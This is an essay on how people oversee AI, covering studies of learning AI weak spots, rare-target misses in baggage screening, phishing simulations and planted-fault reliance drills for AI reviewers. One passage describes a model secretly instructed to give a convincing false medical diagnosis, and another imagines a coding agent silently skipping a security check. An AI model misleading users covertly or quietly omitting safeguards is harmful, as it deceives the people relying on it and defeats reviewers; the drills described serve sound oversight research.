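Under the right conditions, people can learn where a particular AI goes wrong. In 2019, Gagan Bansal and colleagues tested this with an online game, described in *Beyond Accuracy* (not the 2026 paper with the same short title). Players decided whether objects on an assembly line were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin. They could accept Marvin's answer or press a button to compute the right one. Accepting a right answer earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, and computing earned nothing, so accepting was worthwhile only if Marvin had more than an 80% chance of being right. Players couldn't judge the objects themselves, because the game decided at random which kinds were defective. To earn money, they had to work out where Marvin failed, using the results the game showed them after every choice.

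In the simplest version, Marvin was wrong about one kind of object, such as small circles, and right about everything else. Players made better choices as the game went on. One player first learned to distrust small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones and again on a small red one, and realised after about 45 objects that colour didn't matter. Players did worse when Marvin's errors followed two rules instead of one, and generally when the objects had more features.

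How consistently Marvin erred also mattered. When Marvin was wrong about 85% of small circles, for example, and always right about other objects, the share of players making the best choice still rose towards 100%. When Marvin was also wrong about 15% of all other objects, that share stayed close to 50%. Some of those players may have been cautious rather than confused, since they had little to gain from trusting Marvin. With the extra errors, accepting its answer outside the weak spot earned an average of 1 cent, compared with 4 cents when Marvin was always right there.

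Each version had only 25 players. Bansal and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring quarter to exclude people who weren't trying, which probably makes the pattern look easier to learn than it was.

Someone who knows when an AI fails may also be able to prevent the failure. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes a combat game in which researchers had sabotaged the AI to fail in particular situations, such as when an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. Players who understood the sabotage could prevent this failure by luring enemies out of that corner. They were also better at choosing when to use the AI, though they may have been better players to begin with.

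Most overseers get much less feedback than Marvin's players did. Lu and Yin, in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, found that people with little feedback judge a model partly by how often it agrees with them on questions they feel sure about. This is a reasonable shortcut, but it tells them only about areas they already know. An expert Python programmer may find that a coding agent writes excellent Python, then trust it with a language they can't check. Agreement also can't reveal errors that the person and the AI share.

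### Teaching the pattern

People who get too little feedback on the job to learn where an AI goes wrong could be taught the pattern beforehand. *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag, 2021) tested this with 150 online workers who answered questions about Wikipedia passages. The workers could answer each question themselves or leave it to a simulated AI, which was always right on some topics and always wrong on others.

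Fifty of the workers first did nine practice questions. After each one, they saw the correct answer, the AI's answer and some related examples, and wrote down a rule about when to trust the AI. Another 50 had no teaching but, unlike the taught group, could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it. The remaining 50 were taught in a different way, which worked less well. The scores in the table run from 0 to 100 and measure how closely the words of an answer matched those of the correct answer.

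| Questions | Taught | Not taught, but saw the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|
| All | 58.2 | 57.6 |
| Those the worker answered | 67.6 | 57.6 |
| Those the worker left to the AI | 50.7 | 57.8 |

Teaching made almost no difference to the overall score. Taught workers did better on the questions they answered themselves but worse on those they left to the AI, because they accepted its wrong answers more often. The AI alone would have scored 46.7 on the whole test, so the taught workers were hardly better than chance at picking questions it would get right. This comparison is a little unfair to them, since a worker who can see the AI's answer can reject an absurd one.

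Many of the taught workers had not learned the pattern. Only 25 of the 50 wrote accurate rules, which named a topic the AI was good or bad at. Others wrote rules that were irrelevant or too broad, such as "AI is good at people". Workers with accurate rules scored 62.8 overall and the others 53.5, though the first group may have been more careful. Even the workers with accurate rules often failed to follow them. This is discouraging, because the AI's errors were perfectly consistent and the researchers had chosen the examples to reveal them.

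In a later study, *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) supplied the rules themselves. They used software to find the kinds of case where people relied on an AI too much or too little, and a language model to describe each kind. Participants practised on an example of each kind, learned whether they and the AI had been right, and then read the description. They repeated any lesson they got wrong.

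Each group had 50 people, who each judged whether 20 blurred road photos contained a traffic light. With the AI but no lessons, people were right 77.2% of the time, slightly less often than people working alone (78.5%) or the AI alone (79.0%). With lessons, they were right 82.6% of the time. A simpler version of the lessons, with practice and feedback but no descriptions, led to 80.4% accuracy, which was not significantly better than no lessons. It was also not clearly worse than the full version, so the descriptions may have added little.

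These figures combine photos the AI got right with photos it got wrong, so they don't show that people caught more of its errors. People who had the full lessons chose the AI's answer in 25.5% of cases, compared with 16.5% for people without lessons, so some or all of the improvement may have come from accepting more good advice rather than from catching more errors.

Everyone in the study, including people without lessons, had also read a card listing the AI's accuracy on various kinds of photo. For example, the AI was right on 90% of photos with more than five traffic lights, but only 62% of those with one to four. These figures are little help to someone who can't tell whether a blurred photo contains a traffic light. A description of an AI's weaknesses has to use features that the overseer can recognise before knowing the answer.

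Better descriptions of an AI's behaviour may help people learn where it goes wrong. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) told people how an AI performed on particular groups of cases. According to a review by Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, this helped people verify errors and rely on the AI more appropriately in three kinds of task. But Mozannar and colleagues point out that the AI models and descriptions were simulated, and developers may not be able to describe a real model's failures so neatly.

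Blanchard and colleagues found weaker and more mixed evidence for general warnings. A notice that "ChatGPT can make mistakes", which doesn't tell users where to look for them, did not change how medical students used ChatGPT's diagnostic advice.

### Learning to check or learning to avoid

People usually have to see an AI fail to learn where it fails, and they can draw the wrong lesson from that. In the Berlin life-support experiments, one early wrong diagnosis made people check the aid more thoroughly, though they kept using it. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) describes other research in which people stopped using simple algorithms after seeing even minor mistakes, and judged them more harshly than human advisers. Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues named this pattern algorithm aversion in 2015. An overseer who reacts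 this way will catch more faults, but only by also rejecting a lot of good work.

Anthis and colleagues ran an experiment with 577 American adults. Participants watched an AI tool produce ten diagrams and get one, three or five of them wrong. They then bid for the chance to use the tool on new tasks, earning 50 cents each time it succeeded. The bidding rules encouraged them to bid what they thought the chance was worth.

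| Errors seen in ten tasks | Average bid | Rough value of using the tool |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 cents | 45 cents |
| 3 | 24 cents | 35 cents |
| 5 | 21 cents | 25 cents |

The last column is the reward multiplied by the success rate that participants had just seen. It is only a rough guide, because success also depended on people's own prompts and some people dislike gambling. As this value fell by 20 cents, bids fell by only 6 cents. People were reluctant to use even the best tool, but they don't seem to have overreacted to additional errors and, if anything, adjusted too little.

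The two experiments also gave people different ways to respond to an error. Berlin students who knew the aid sometimes failed could respond by checking each diagnosis. The people bidding for the diagram tool could only pay for it or go without. An organisation that shows its staff an AI's failures should probably also show them how to check the AI's work, or they may learn only to avoid using it.

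The order in which people see an AI's errors and successes may also matter. People who see several errors first might reject a good system, while people who see a long run of successes first might stop checking. The Berlin experiment can't settle this because it compared an early failure with no earlier failure, rather than with the same failure later. To isolate the effect of order, researchers have to show everyone the same right and wrong answers and change only the sequence.

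### Why language models are harder to learn

Marvin was wrong about small circles, but language models' weaknesses are rarely so clearly defined. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the abilities of leading systems as "jagged", meaning that the systems do well at some difficult tasks but fail at simpler ones. The simpler tasks it listed in February included counting the objects in an image and recovering from basic errors in long pieces of work. An overseer who expects an AI to struggle with whatever people find hard will often check the wrong things.

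Jaggedness alone may not deter people from using a tool. In the diagram experiment, some participants saw the tool fail on the simplest diagrams and others saw it fail on the most complex ones. Their average bids were 23 and 25 cents, a difference that could easily be chance. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people can work with a strange pattern of abilities if they can see it clearly. Calculators, for example, have very different abilities from people, but everyone knows what they can do. Both patterns in this experiment were easy to see, whereas a language model's pattern usually isn't.

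Language models also often change their answer when someone rephrases a question or asks it again, as Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) note in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. For the user, this resembles the version of the Marvin game that players struggled to learn, in which errors could happen anywhere.

The lessons that worked for traffic lights made no difference when people answered multiple-choice exam questions with GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model. Participants got 75.0% right without lessons and 74.4% with them. Mozannar and colleagues think this was partly because the model was much better at the questions than the participants, who scored 52.8% alone. If so, lessons will help less as models improve, since knowing that an answer is suspect doesn't help much if the overseer can't work out a better one. The researchers also note that the model's explanations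 often expressed uncertainty, so people may have learned from them much of what the lessons taught.

People could learn to recognise the signs of a bad answer on any topic, instead of learning which topics a model gets wrong. Kim and colleagues gave 308 people difficult factual questions along with answers from a language model. When the model explained its answer, people were more likely to follow it, whether the answer was right or wrong. When it gave clickable sources, they were more likely to follow right answers and less likely to follow wrong ones. They also followed wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself. But only 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, so someone who relied on this sign alone would miss most of the errors.

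Software could try to mark a model's weak spots for the user. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people a model's answers to eight hard medical questions, four of which it had got wrong. Some people also saw how uncertain the model was about the whole answer, each step of its reasoning or each word. Marking individual words made people agree with the model more, and marking the steps made them look things up less. None of the markings reliably improved people's accuracy. Models can be confident when they are wrong, so an unmarked passage may look safer than it is.

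Whether people can learn where a particular AI goes wrong remains largely untested. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that little earlier research has compared patterns of AI errors. The clearest evidence that people can learn such a pattern still comes from a game with coloured shapes.

### When an update moves the errors

Even accurate knowledge of a model's weaknesses can go out of date when the developer replaces the model. A new version can fix old weaknesses and introduce new ones, while users keep the habits they learned from the old version.

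Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 changes made by a coding agent, half of them to a database and half to a website's appearance. The reviewer has learned that the agent is bad at databases, so they read the database changes closely and catch 84% of the faults, but skim the website changes and catch only 20%. Then an update makes the agent much better at databases and worse at websites.

| | Database faults | Website faults | Faults the reviewer misses |
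|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 100 | 10 | 24 |
| After the update, with old habits | 10 | 60 | 50 |
| After the update, with habits reversed | 10 | 60 | 18 |

The updated agent makes 36% fewer errors, but about twice as many get past the experienced reviewer. A newcomer who knows nothing about the agent and gives both kinds of change equal attention would catch 52% of all errors, missing 53 before the update and 34 after it. The experienced reviewer's knowledge therefore makes them much better than the newcomer before the update and worse after it.

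In a separate 2019 study, summarised in *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal and colleagues showed that this can happen with real people. An update that made an AI more accurate could still make the person and the AI perform worse together if it introduced errors where the person had learned to trust the AI. They measure an update's compatibility by the share of cases the old version got right that the new version still gets right. In the example, compatibility could be as high as 94% and still allow for 50 new website faults that the reviewer has no reason to expect.

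In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), Bansal and colleagues recommend that developers updating an AI train the new version to avoid errors in cases where users have learned to trust the old one. This is easier for a system with one narrow task than for a language model that millions of people use for different things, with different ideas of where it is reliable.

The reviewer may also take a long time to notice how the agent has changed. Because they skim the website changes, they find few of the new faults there and have no reason to stop skimming. They read the database changes closely and see that the agent has improved there, which may convince them that it is better at everything. To avoid this, they could closely read a random sample of every kind of change after each update. In a sample of 25 website changes, they would find 2.5 faults on average, compared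 with 0.4 before the update.

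## Do planted faults keep people alert when real ones are rare?

As an AI system improves, its overseer may check hundreds of outputs in a row without finding a fault. People who search X-ray images for weapons or tumours have long worked under these conditions, and psychologists have found that they miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. This is called the prevalence effect, where prevalence is the share of inspected items that contain a target.

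Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed in 2005 that people searching simulated baggage X-rays miss more targets when targets are rare. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, a later study of possible remedies, people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when one in a hundred did.

Professionals also miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes a study in which specialists missed 30% of a set of cancers in the clinic but only 12% of the same cancers in a test where cancers were common. A test differs from ordinary clinical work in other ways too, so rarity may not explain the whole gap. Weatherford, Roberson and Erickson (2021), in *When experience does not promote expertise*, found that security professionals also fail to detect fake IDs when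 these are rare.

People may be most likely to miss the rarest targets. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports an analysis of Airport Scanner, a mobile game in which players search luggage for contraband. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of the ultra-rare ones. But some of the ultra-rare items may have been harder to recognise.

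### Why people miss rare targets

When targets become rare, people mainly change their criterion, demanding more evidence before they report one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. On average, the criterion shifted 1.8 standard deviations towards reporting nothing, a very large effect. Sensitivity, the ability to tell targets from non-targets, changed by an average of 0.13 standard deviations, which could have been due to chance. Smaller studies reported larger criterion shifts, so the true shift may be smaller than the average, but it appeared in both novices and professionals.

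People may also give up sooner when targets are rare. On Wolfe's account, a searcher has one threshold for calling something a target and another for how long to keep looking, and rarity raises the first and lowers the second.

Both changes seem to depend on how common people believe targets to be. In one experiment described by Caruso and colleagues, people caught more real targets after researchers falsely told them they had missed some. Accurate feedback can have the opposite effect. The shift in criterion was larger in studies where researchers told people after every image whether they had been right. If 98 images in 100 are harmless, nearly all of that feedback confirms there was nothing to find.

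In experiments on road hazards and on cancerous blood cells, the prevalence effect disappeared when people got no feedback. This could be good news for AI oversight, because reviewers seldom learn whether the outputs they approved were sound. But I wouldn't rely on it, because radiologists rarely find out straight away whether they were right either, and the specialists in the mammography study still missed far more cancers in the clinic.

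### Bursts of frequent targets

In 2007, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to help people find more rare targets, including having them search in pairs and making them respond more slowly. Only one increased the number found, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*.

Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, describe the successful remedy. People searched 1,000 simulated bags, 2% of which contained a weapon, and got no feedback. Among these, the experimenters inserted ten bursts of 40 bags, half of which contained a weapon, and gave feedback on those. The miss rate on the ordinary bags fell to the rate in the bursts. But false alarms rose and sensitivity stayed about the same, so the bursts had made people more willing to report a weapon without making them better at recognising one.

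That trade gets worse when faults are very rare. In the first section's example, where one output in ten was faulty, moving from an accepting criterion to a neutral one added fewer than four false alarms for each extra fault caught. If one in 10,000 were faulty, the same move would add about 4,000. An airport might accept that many false alarms to catch a bomb, but few software teams would accept them to catch an ordinary bug. Planted faults are therefore much more useful if they also improve sensitivity.

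They sometimes do. In 2013, Wolfe and colleagues tested newly trained US airport screeners on five sets of bags. Threats were common in the fourth set and rare in the others, according to Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*. The screeners did better on the fourth set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth. Chen and Howe report that sensitivity rose both in this study and in a similar one of people who screen for cervical cancer. They suggest that bursts of frequent targets restore sensitivity only in tasks where rarity had reduced it. Some of the gain on the fifth set could also have come from practice, since the screeners had already done four sets.

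The effect of a burst wears off within a few dozen images, so Chen and Howe tried planting targets continuously. They compared this with double reading, used in Australian breast screening, in which two people examine every image and a third settles disagreements. In their alternative, only one person examined each real image, and the time saved went to planted targets, about five for every seven real images. The observers knew about the planted targets and why they were there.

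With planted targets, people searching for a letter T took an average of 23 seconds to decide that an image contained none, compared with 14 seconds under double reading. They found more targets but probably also raised more false alarms. In a second experiment with shapes resembling tumours, hits and false alarms both rose again, and sensitivity was about the same under either system. Chen and Howe concluded that they could not recommend a clinical trial. However, each experiment had only 14 initial observers, so they could easily have missed a moderate benefit. They also compared planted targets with double reading, which is a harder test than comparing them with a single reader and no planted targets.

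### How airports plant threats

Airports have planted fake threats during normal operations for decades. In *One year later*, Schwaninger and Wales trace the idea further back, to a 1964 discussion of radar operators and industrial inspectors by the psychologist Donald Broadbent.

The airport version is called threat image projection. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works at one European airport. The software occasionally adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb at a random position in the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. The screener doesn't know which bags the software has altered. If the screener sees something suspicious and presses a button, the software immediately shows whether it added a threat. If it did, the screener examines the bag again without the added image. If it didn't, staff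 search the bag or test it for traces of explosives. The software also tells screeners when they have missed a planted threat.

The system alters 1% to 4% of bags at most airports that use it, and altered 2.9% at this one. European rules require extra training for screeners whose catch rate falls below a threshold, and some airports reward or penalise staff based on their scores.

People defend the system by claiming that planted threats measure how well screeners perform, teach them to recognise weapons, and keep them alert. These claims are easy to confuse, but each needs its own evidence, because planted threats could measure performance well without teaching screeners anything, or keep them alert while measuring performance poorly.

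### Do the scores measure performance?

The evidence is strongest for using planted faults to measure how well people detect threats. Buser and colleagues analysed 1.2 million planted threats shown to 728 screeners over four years, and compared the screeners' scores with their results in nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which auditors tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint in their baggage. Screeners who caught more planted threats also caught more of the auditors' items. A score one standard deviation higher went with nearly 50% better odds of catching an item, which is roughly equivalent to catching 85% of items instead of the average 79%.

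Earlier evidence was weaker. A 2017 study by Stephen Mitroff and colleagues, which Buser and colleagues discuss, found a moderate correlation between the two kinds of test in one dataset and none in another.

The scores are better for comparing screeners than for estimating how many real threats get through, because screeners caught a larger share of planted threats than of the auditors' items. Planted threats may be easier to catch because they look fake. For *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta and colleagues (2022) asked 51 screeners to rate 600 images from their own airport. The screeners judged 34% to contain a visible flaw or an implausible scene. For example, a bomb seemed to pass through the solid heel of a shoe, and a gun lay on top of a small purse, where a terrorist would be unlikely to hide it. Most of the problems arose when the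 software placed the threat among loose items in a tray.

These flaws make planted threats only slightly easier to find overall. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, had another 83 screeners search the same images. A threat at an odd angle to everything around it was easier to find, by about 6.5 percentage points, but a threat that seemed to pass through another object was not. Only about one image in six had the first flaw, so removing it would raise the airport's miss rate from 11.7% to 12.8%. The gap between planted threats and covert tests at Buser's airport probably has other causes as well. Auditors choose where to hide an item, but the software places it at random, sometimes in plain view, where a gun is easy to find however realistic it looks.

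Scores for individual screeners are also noisy, because some happen to get easier threats than others. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people rather than luck. In *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) recommended pooling enough data for statistical analysis and using a large, representative library of threats. In their data, checked-baggage scores had a reliability above 0.7, but cabin-baggage scores reached 0.58 at most, possibly because nearly everyone did well on cabin baggage.

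Buser and colleagues found the same problem developing over time. In the first six months they studied, 93 planted threats per screener were enough for a reliability of 0.7, which is adequate for comparing groups. In the last six months, 189 were needed, because most screeners were catching nearly everything and luck accounted for more of the remaining differences. Researchers recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 for decisions about individuals. Reaching that level in the last six months required 324 planted threats per screener, and 82% of the screeners had seen fewer. Many of them could therefore have been given extra training, or not given it, partly because of luck.

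A more basic weakness is that the scores leave out false alarms. The system counted the ordinary bags each screener rejected, but many of those rejections were right because the bags contained forbidden liquids or laptops that passengers should have taken out. Earlier studies of operational records, including one by Meuter and Lacherez in 2016, also lacked false alarm rates. A score could therefore rise because screeners became more suspicious rather than more skilled. Showing screeners complete stored images of bags, some with a threat and some without, would solve the problem because the airport would know which rejections were wrong.

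### Do they teach people what threats look like?

At the airport Buser and colleagues studied, the average catch rate for planted threats rose over the four years. The rise is consistent with the system teaching screeners to recognise weapons, but they could not rule out that screeners had come to recognise the stored images, or that the airport had improved its hiring or training.

Memory for particular images seems unlikely to explain all of it. Someone who worked there throughout would have encountered about 2,800 planted threats, drawn from two libraries of roughly 1,000 images each, so they would have seen a typical image only once or twice. But each weapon appeared in four images taken from different angles, so they could have become familiar with the weapons themselves. That would be real learning, although it would help most with weapons like those in the libraries.

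Laboratory training does teach people to recognise threats, but sometimes only threats similar to those they trained on. Innovations Report's *Airport baggage screeners may need continuing education, study indicates* describes an experiment in which 16 volunteers became more efficient at finding knives in X-rays, but lost the improvement when the knives changed size. Their training was also much more concentrated than seeing a few planted threats during a shift. Many airports also give screeners separate computer-based training that gets harder as they improve. To find out what screeners learn from planted threats beyond this training, an airport would have to withhold the threats from some screeners and compare both groups on covert tests.

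### Do they keep people alert?

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) provides the best laboratory evidence on alertness. Students searched displays of letters for a T among similar Ls. In the ordinary block, one display in ten contained a T, and students got no feedback. In the other block, the experimenters scattered 50 extra displays that always contained a T, and circled it in red after the student responded. With these extra displays, students found more of the ordinary Ts without raising more false alarms. Spreading the extra displays out worked as well as presenting them in a burst halfway through.

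The gain was useful but modest. In a later experiment with 81 students and two possible targets, a T and an O, the catch rate for ordinary targets rose from 68.7% to 74.4%. False alarms were too rare throughout to calculate sensitivity. An L is easy to tell from a T once you look straight at it, so the students mostly missed targets because they didn't look in the right place. Faults in an AI's work are often hard to recognise even when a reviewer is looking at them, and in those cases planted faults might well lead to more false alarms.

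Planted targets may also improve something narrower than general alertness. In a version of the experiment where every planted target was the same letter, students got better at finding that letter but no better at finding the other one. Greater alertness should have helped them find both.

Eye tracking gave a similar result. Before deciding that a display of 24 items contained no target, students looked at 16.8 different items with planted targets and 16.5 without, a difference that could be chance. With planted targets, however, they looked first at shapes resembling the letter the experimenters had planted most often. The planted targets had taught them what to look for more than they had made them look harder. Students in the other three experiments did spend about 5% to 8% longer on displays without a target, which suggests some extra effort, but the extra time did not help them find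 the letter that was never planted.

Wolfe's experiments in 2007 suggest that planted faults need not match real ones exactly. People were better at finding a rare tool when a different kind of tool appeared often, but showing them a water bottle in 44% of images did not help them find a gun that appeared in 1%.

Becker and colleagues also tested whether the feedback was necessary. Students improved even without it, apparently because meeting more targets made them expect more. But they missed about 30% of the planted targets, and overlooked targets can't change what people expect. Only the group with feedback got better at finding the letter planted less often. This fits with the finding that feedback on every item makes the prevalence effect worse, because that feedback mostly reminds people that faults are rare, whereas feedback only on planted faults reminds them that faults exist.

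It is hard to say how much of this applies to airports, because the laboratory studies planted targets far more often. Becker and colleagues planted them in a sixth to a quarter of all displays, whereas the airport in Buser's study planted threats in 2.9% of bags. Most of the experiments in the meta-analysis by Caruso and colleagues used a prevalence between 2% and 5% as their low condition, in which people miss too many targets. Projection may therefore raise the prevalence of threats from almost nothing to a level at which people still miss many of them. Even that increase could help a lot if the Airport Scanner results are a guide, since players missed a far larger share of ultra-rare items than of items that appeared just over 1% of the time.

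Becker and colleagues cite a study by Catchpole and colleagues, which found that detection rates rose in airports that had adopted a system of planted threats compared with airports that had not. Screeners also said that the system made the work more engaging. This is encouraging, but airports that adopt such a system may also differ in their equipment, management or training. None of the studies described here randomly assigned working screeners to work with or without planted threats. Outsiders can't easily make this comparison themselves, because the US classifies performance data as sensitive security information.

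Planted threats could even make screeners less careful with real ones. If something in a bag looks suspicious and the software shows a message that it added nothing, the suspicious item is really in the bag. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who have only ever met threats through the system may take this message to mean that the bag is safe. The researchers recommend frequent covert tests with real items, so that screeners continue to expect threats that the software did not create.

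### Fake phishing emails

Many employers plant faults in a different kind of work. They send staff fake phishing emails, which imitate messages that try to steal passwords, and show a short lesson to anyone who clicks the link. A large randomised experiment has tested this practice, and its results are discouraging.

In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025), Grant Ho and colleagues report on ten rounds of fake phishing emails sent over eight months to more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health, a hospital system in California. They randomly assigned employees to receive either no lesson after clicking or one of several kinds. On average, employees assigned to a lesson failed later tests only 1.7 percentage points less often than those assigned to none. Most people spent little time on the lesson. Employees who had recently completed the annual security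 course did no better than other employees, though that comparison was not randomised.

The wording of the email mattered much more than the training. Fewer than 2% of recipients clicked on a request to update their Outlook password, but about 31% clicked on a notice about a supposed change to the holiday policy. An employer that sent the holiday email in January and the password email in June could easily mistake the drop in clicks for an effect of its training.

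The experiment tested the effect of the lessons. Employees without lessons still received the fake emails so that the researchers could measure how often they clicked. If the emails themselves had made everyone more careful, both groups would have improved and comparing them would not have revealed the effect, so the experiment doesn't show that planting faults is useless. But people who clicked and saw no explanation may never have learned that the email was a test, so there is little reason to expect a large benefit from the emails alone.

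Several differences could explain why planted threats look more promising at airports.

| | Airport screeners | Hospital employees |
|---|---|---|
| Planted faults | About 345 per person in six months | Up to 10 per person in eight months |
| Feedback | After every planted threat, caught or missed | A lesson only after clicking |
| Main task at the time | Looking for threats | Other work |

How often faults are planted probably matters a great deal. A screener sees planted threats often enough to expect another soon. An employee who gets a simulated phishing email every few weeks reads hundreds of genuine emails in between, so the tests barely change how common phishing seems.

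Feedback also differs. A screener who finds a planted gun learns immediately that the search was worthwhile, whereas someone in the phishing programme who recognises the fake and deletes it gets no feedback. Only people who fail the test see the lesson, and they can close it to get back to what they were doing.

I suspect the most important factor is whether searching for faults is the person's main job, although no study here isolates it. An X-ray screener does nothing but search, usually for about 20 minutes before rotating to another position. A nurse reads email in order to answer it, and has to stay suspicious while doing so. The flight-simulator experiments, in which complacency depended on having other tasks, are consistent with this.

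Differences in research quality may also partly explain the contrast. A randomised trial tested phishing lessons on thousands of people at work, while the evidence that projected threats keep screeners alert comes from student experiments and a comparison between airports. An equally rigorous trial at airports might also find a small effect.

Some people who oversee AI work much like a screener, such as someone employed to review a medical AI's reports all morning. Others are closer to the nurse, such as a programmer who approves an agent's commands while trying to finish a feature. A planted command once a month would probably help that programmer as little as the fake emails helped the hospital.

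## How should planted-fault drills for AI reviewers be run?

An employer can test whether reviewers catch an AI's mistakes by borrowing the airports' method and adding some mistakes on purpose. Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024) call this a reliance drill in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*. They define it as an exercise that deliberately makes a real AI system less effective, to test whether people follow its advice on problems they would have solved better alone.

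To plant a fault, an investigator can edit the AI's answers by hand or secretly instruct the model to mislead. Hunter and colleagues demonstrate the second method with GPT-4o Mini, a small OpenAI model, and an exam question about a patient with an unusual heart sound. The model usually gave the right diagnosis, a hole between the heart's upper chambers. When secretly instructed to give a convincing false answer, it chose a narrowed valve and explained how that would produce the sound.

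Hunter and colleagues would label anyone who accepted this answer "potentially" over-reliant. The qualifier matters because a student who would have got the question wrong anyway needs to learn more cardiology rather than be more vigilant.

### From choosing the fault to debriefing

The proposal has five steps, which Hunter and colleagues illustrate with doctors who use an AI to draft replies to patients' emails. First, the investigator chooses a fault that is serious but not obvious. Doctors usually give accurate information, so any error that could harm a patient makes the AI's draft worse than the doctor's own. In work where speed also matters, the line between tolerable and unacceptable errors may be unclear, so the investigator can plant errors of varying severity and see which ones reviewers miss.

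The second step is to assess the risk. An unannounced drill during normal work shows how people really behave, but the planted fault could do harm if nobody stops it in time. The email software could block sending during a drill, and doctors could suspend drills when a patient needs an urgent reply. For nuclear command and control, Hunter and colleagues rule out live drills.

The investigator then runs the drill, in perhaps one email in a thousand, and afterwards corrects any harm it caused. Some harms are hard to see, such as staff becoming anxious about being tricked, rejecting good advice, or switching to AI tools that their employer doesn't monitor. Hunter and colleagues recommend a debriefing after each drill to explain its purpose and discourage people from overcorrecting. The last step is to deal with overreliance, first with a warning and then with a training course for people who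 keep failing. If many people fail, the employer should change the work, for example by adding fail-safes or, in extreme cases, by removing the AI.

Planting a fault in one email in a thousand is probably too infrequent. A doctor who sends 50 AI-drafted emails a day would face a drill about once a month, which is no more often than the hospital employees in California received fake phishing emails. Hunter and colleagues present phishing simulations as a model for reliance drills, but they wrote before the large trial that found little benefit from phishing lessons.

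### What trials have found

Hunter and colleagues also designed a trial to test their proposal, but nobody seems to have run it. At least about 150 medical students would answer difficult multiple-choice questions without AI, with AI, or with AI plus one or two drill questions followed by feedback. Comparing the two AI groups would show whether the drill reduced overreliance, and their total scores would show whether it made people reject too much good advice.

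In the closest experiment, *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent's code was correct in one task, failed the automatic tests in another, and in the third contained a defect that the tests did not detect. The instructions explained that the tests covered only basic functionality. After the first round, participants saw how their solutions had really done.

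Participants fixed the silent defect in 10 of 36 cases (27.8%) in the first round and 18 of 35 (51.4%) in the second. They were no more likely to check beyond the required tests in the second round (over 91% did so in both), but they recognised the defect in 54% of cases, up from 31%. They seem to have learned to check better rather than more often, which is what a drill should achieve.

However, no group did both rounds without feedback, so some or all of the improvement may have come from practice with the tasks. One participant said failing a task suggested "a trap in the questions". Someone who checks harder because they expect traps may stop doing so when the experiment ends. The main results also don't include how often people "corrected" code that was already right.

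The experiment also gives reason to doubt that one drill has a lasting effect. Participants fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came immediately after a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues call this suggestive, because the second figure comes from six people. In the Berlin life-support experiments, by contrast, one early failure kept people checking for two hours.

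Participants who used AI agents more were no better at fixing silent defects, but more skilled programmers were. The success rate rose from 17% among beginners to 57% among advanced programmers, though those groups had only six and seven people. In 34 of the 43 cases where participants left a defect in place, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5, so an employer can't replace a drill by asking reviewers how sure they are.

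Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026) describe a related idea in *To Tab or Not to Tab*. Their code-completion tool for students, Clover, presents attention checks during programming tasks. Students who accepted more of the AI's suggestions did worse on the checks, and those who spent longer looking at suggestions did better. These results make it more plausible that such checks measure engagement, but they don't show that the checks increase it.

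### Choosing the faults

People who train on one kind of failure may learn to catch only that kind, so a drill needs faults of every type the AI is likely to produce. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), for example, lists 62 types of error found in psychology papers and tests AI reviewers on 100 errors planted in ten papers. The first planted errors were so basic that the AI reviewers found them all. Making good errors required deleting text as well as inserting mistakes, so that a careful reader would notice something important was missing.

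An employer who plants only wrong numbers and broken code would leave out a large class of faults, those in which the AI omits a necessary step. For example, a coding agent that skips a security check leaves no faulty line for the reviewer to find, so the reviewer has to know that the check should be there.

It is hard to predict how difficult a planted fault will be. Participants in the Python experiment fixed one silent defect 75% of the time and another only 8%, a difference that had not shown up in the pilot. If an employer plants easy faults in January and hard ones in June, reviewers will seem to have got worse. Using several faults of each type and varying which reviewer gets which ones would reduce this problem. The faults also need to stay hard, because scores are less informative once reviewers catch nearly everything, as Buser and colleagues found.

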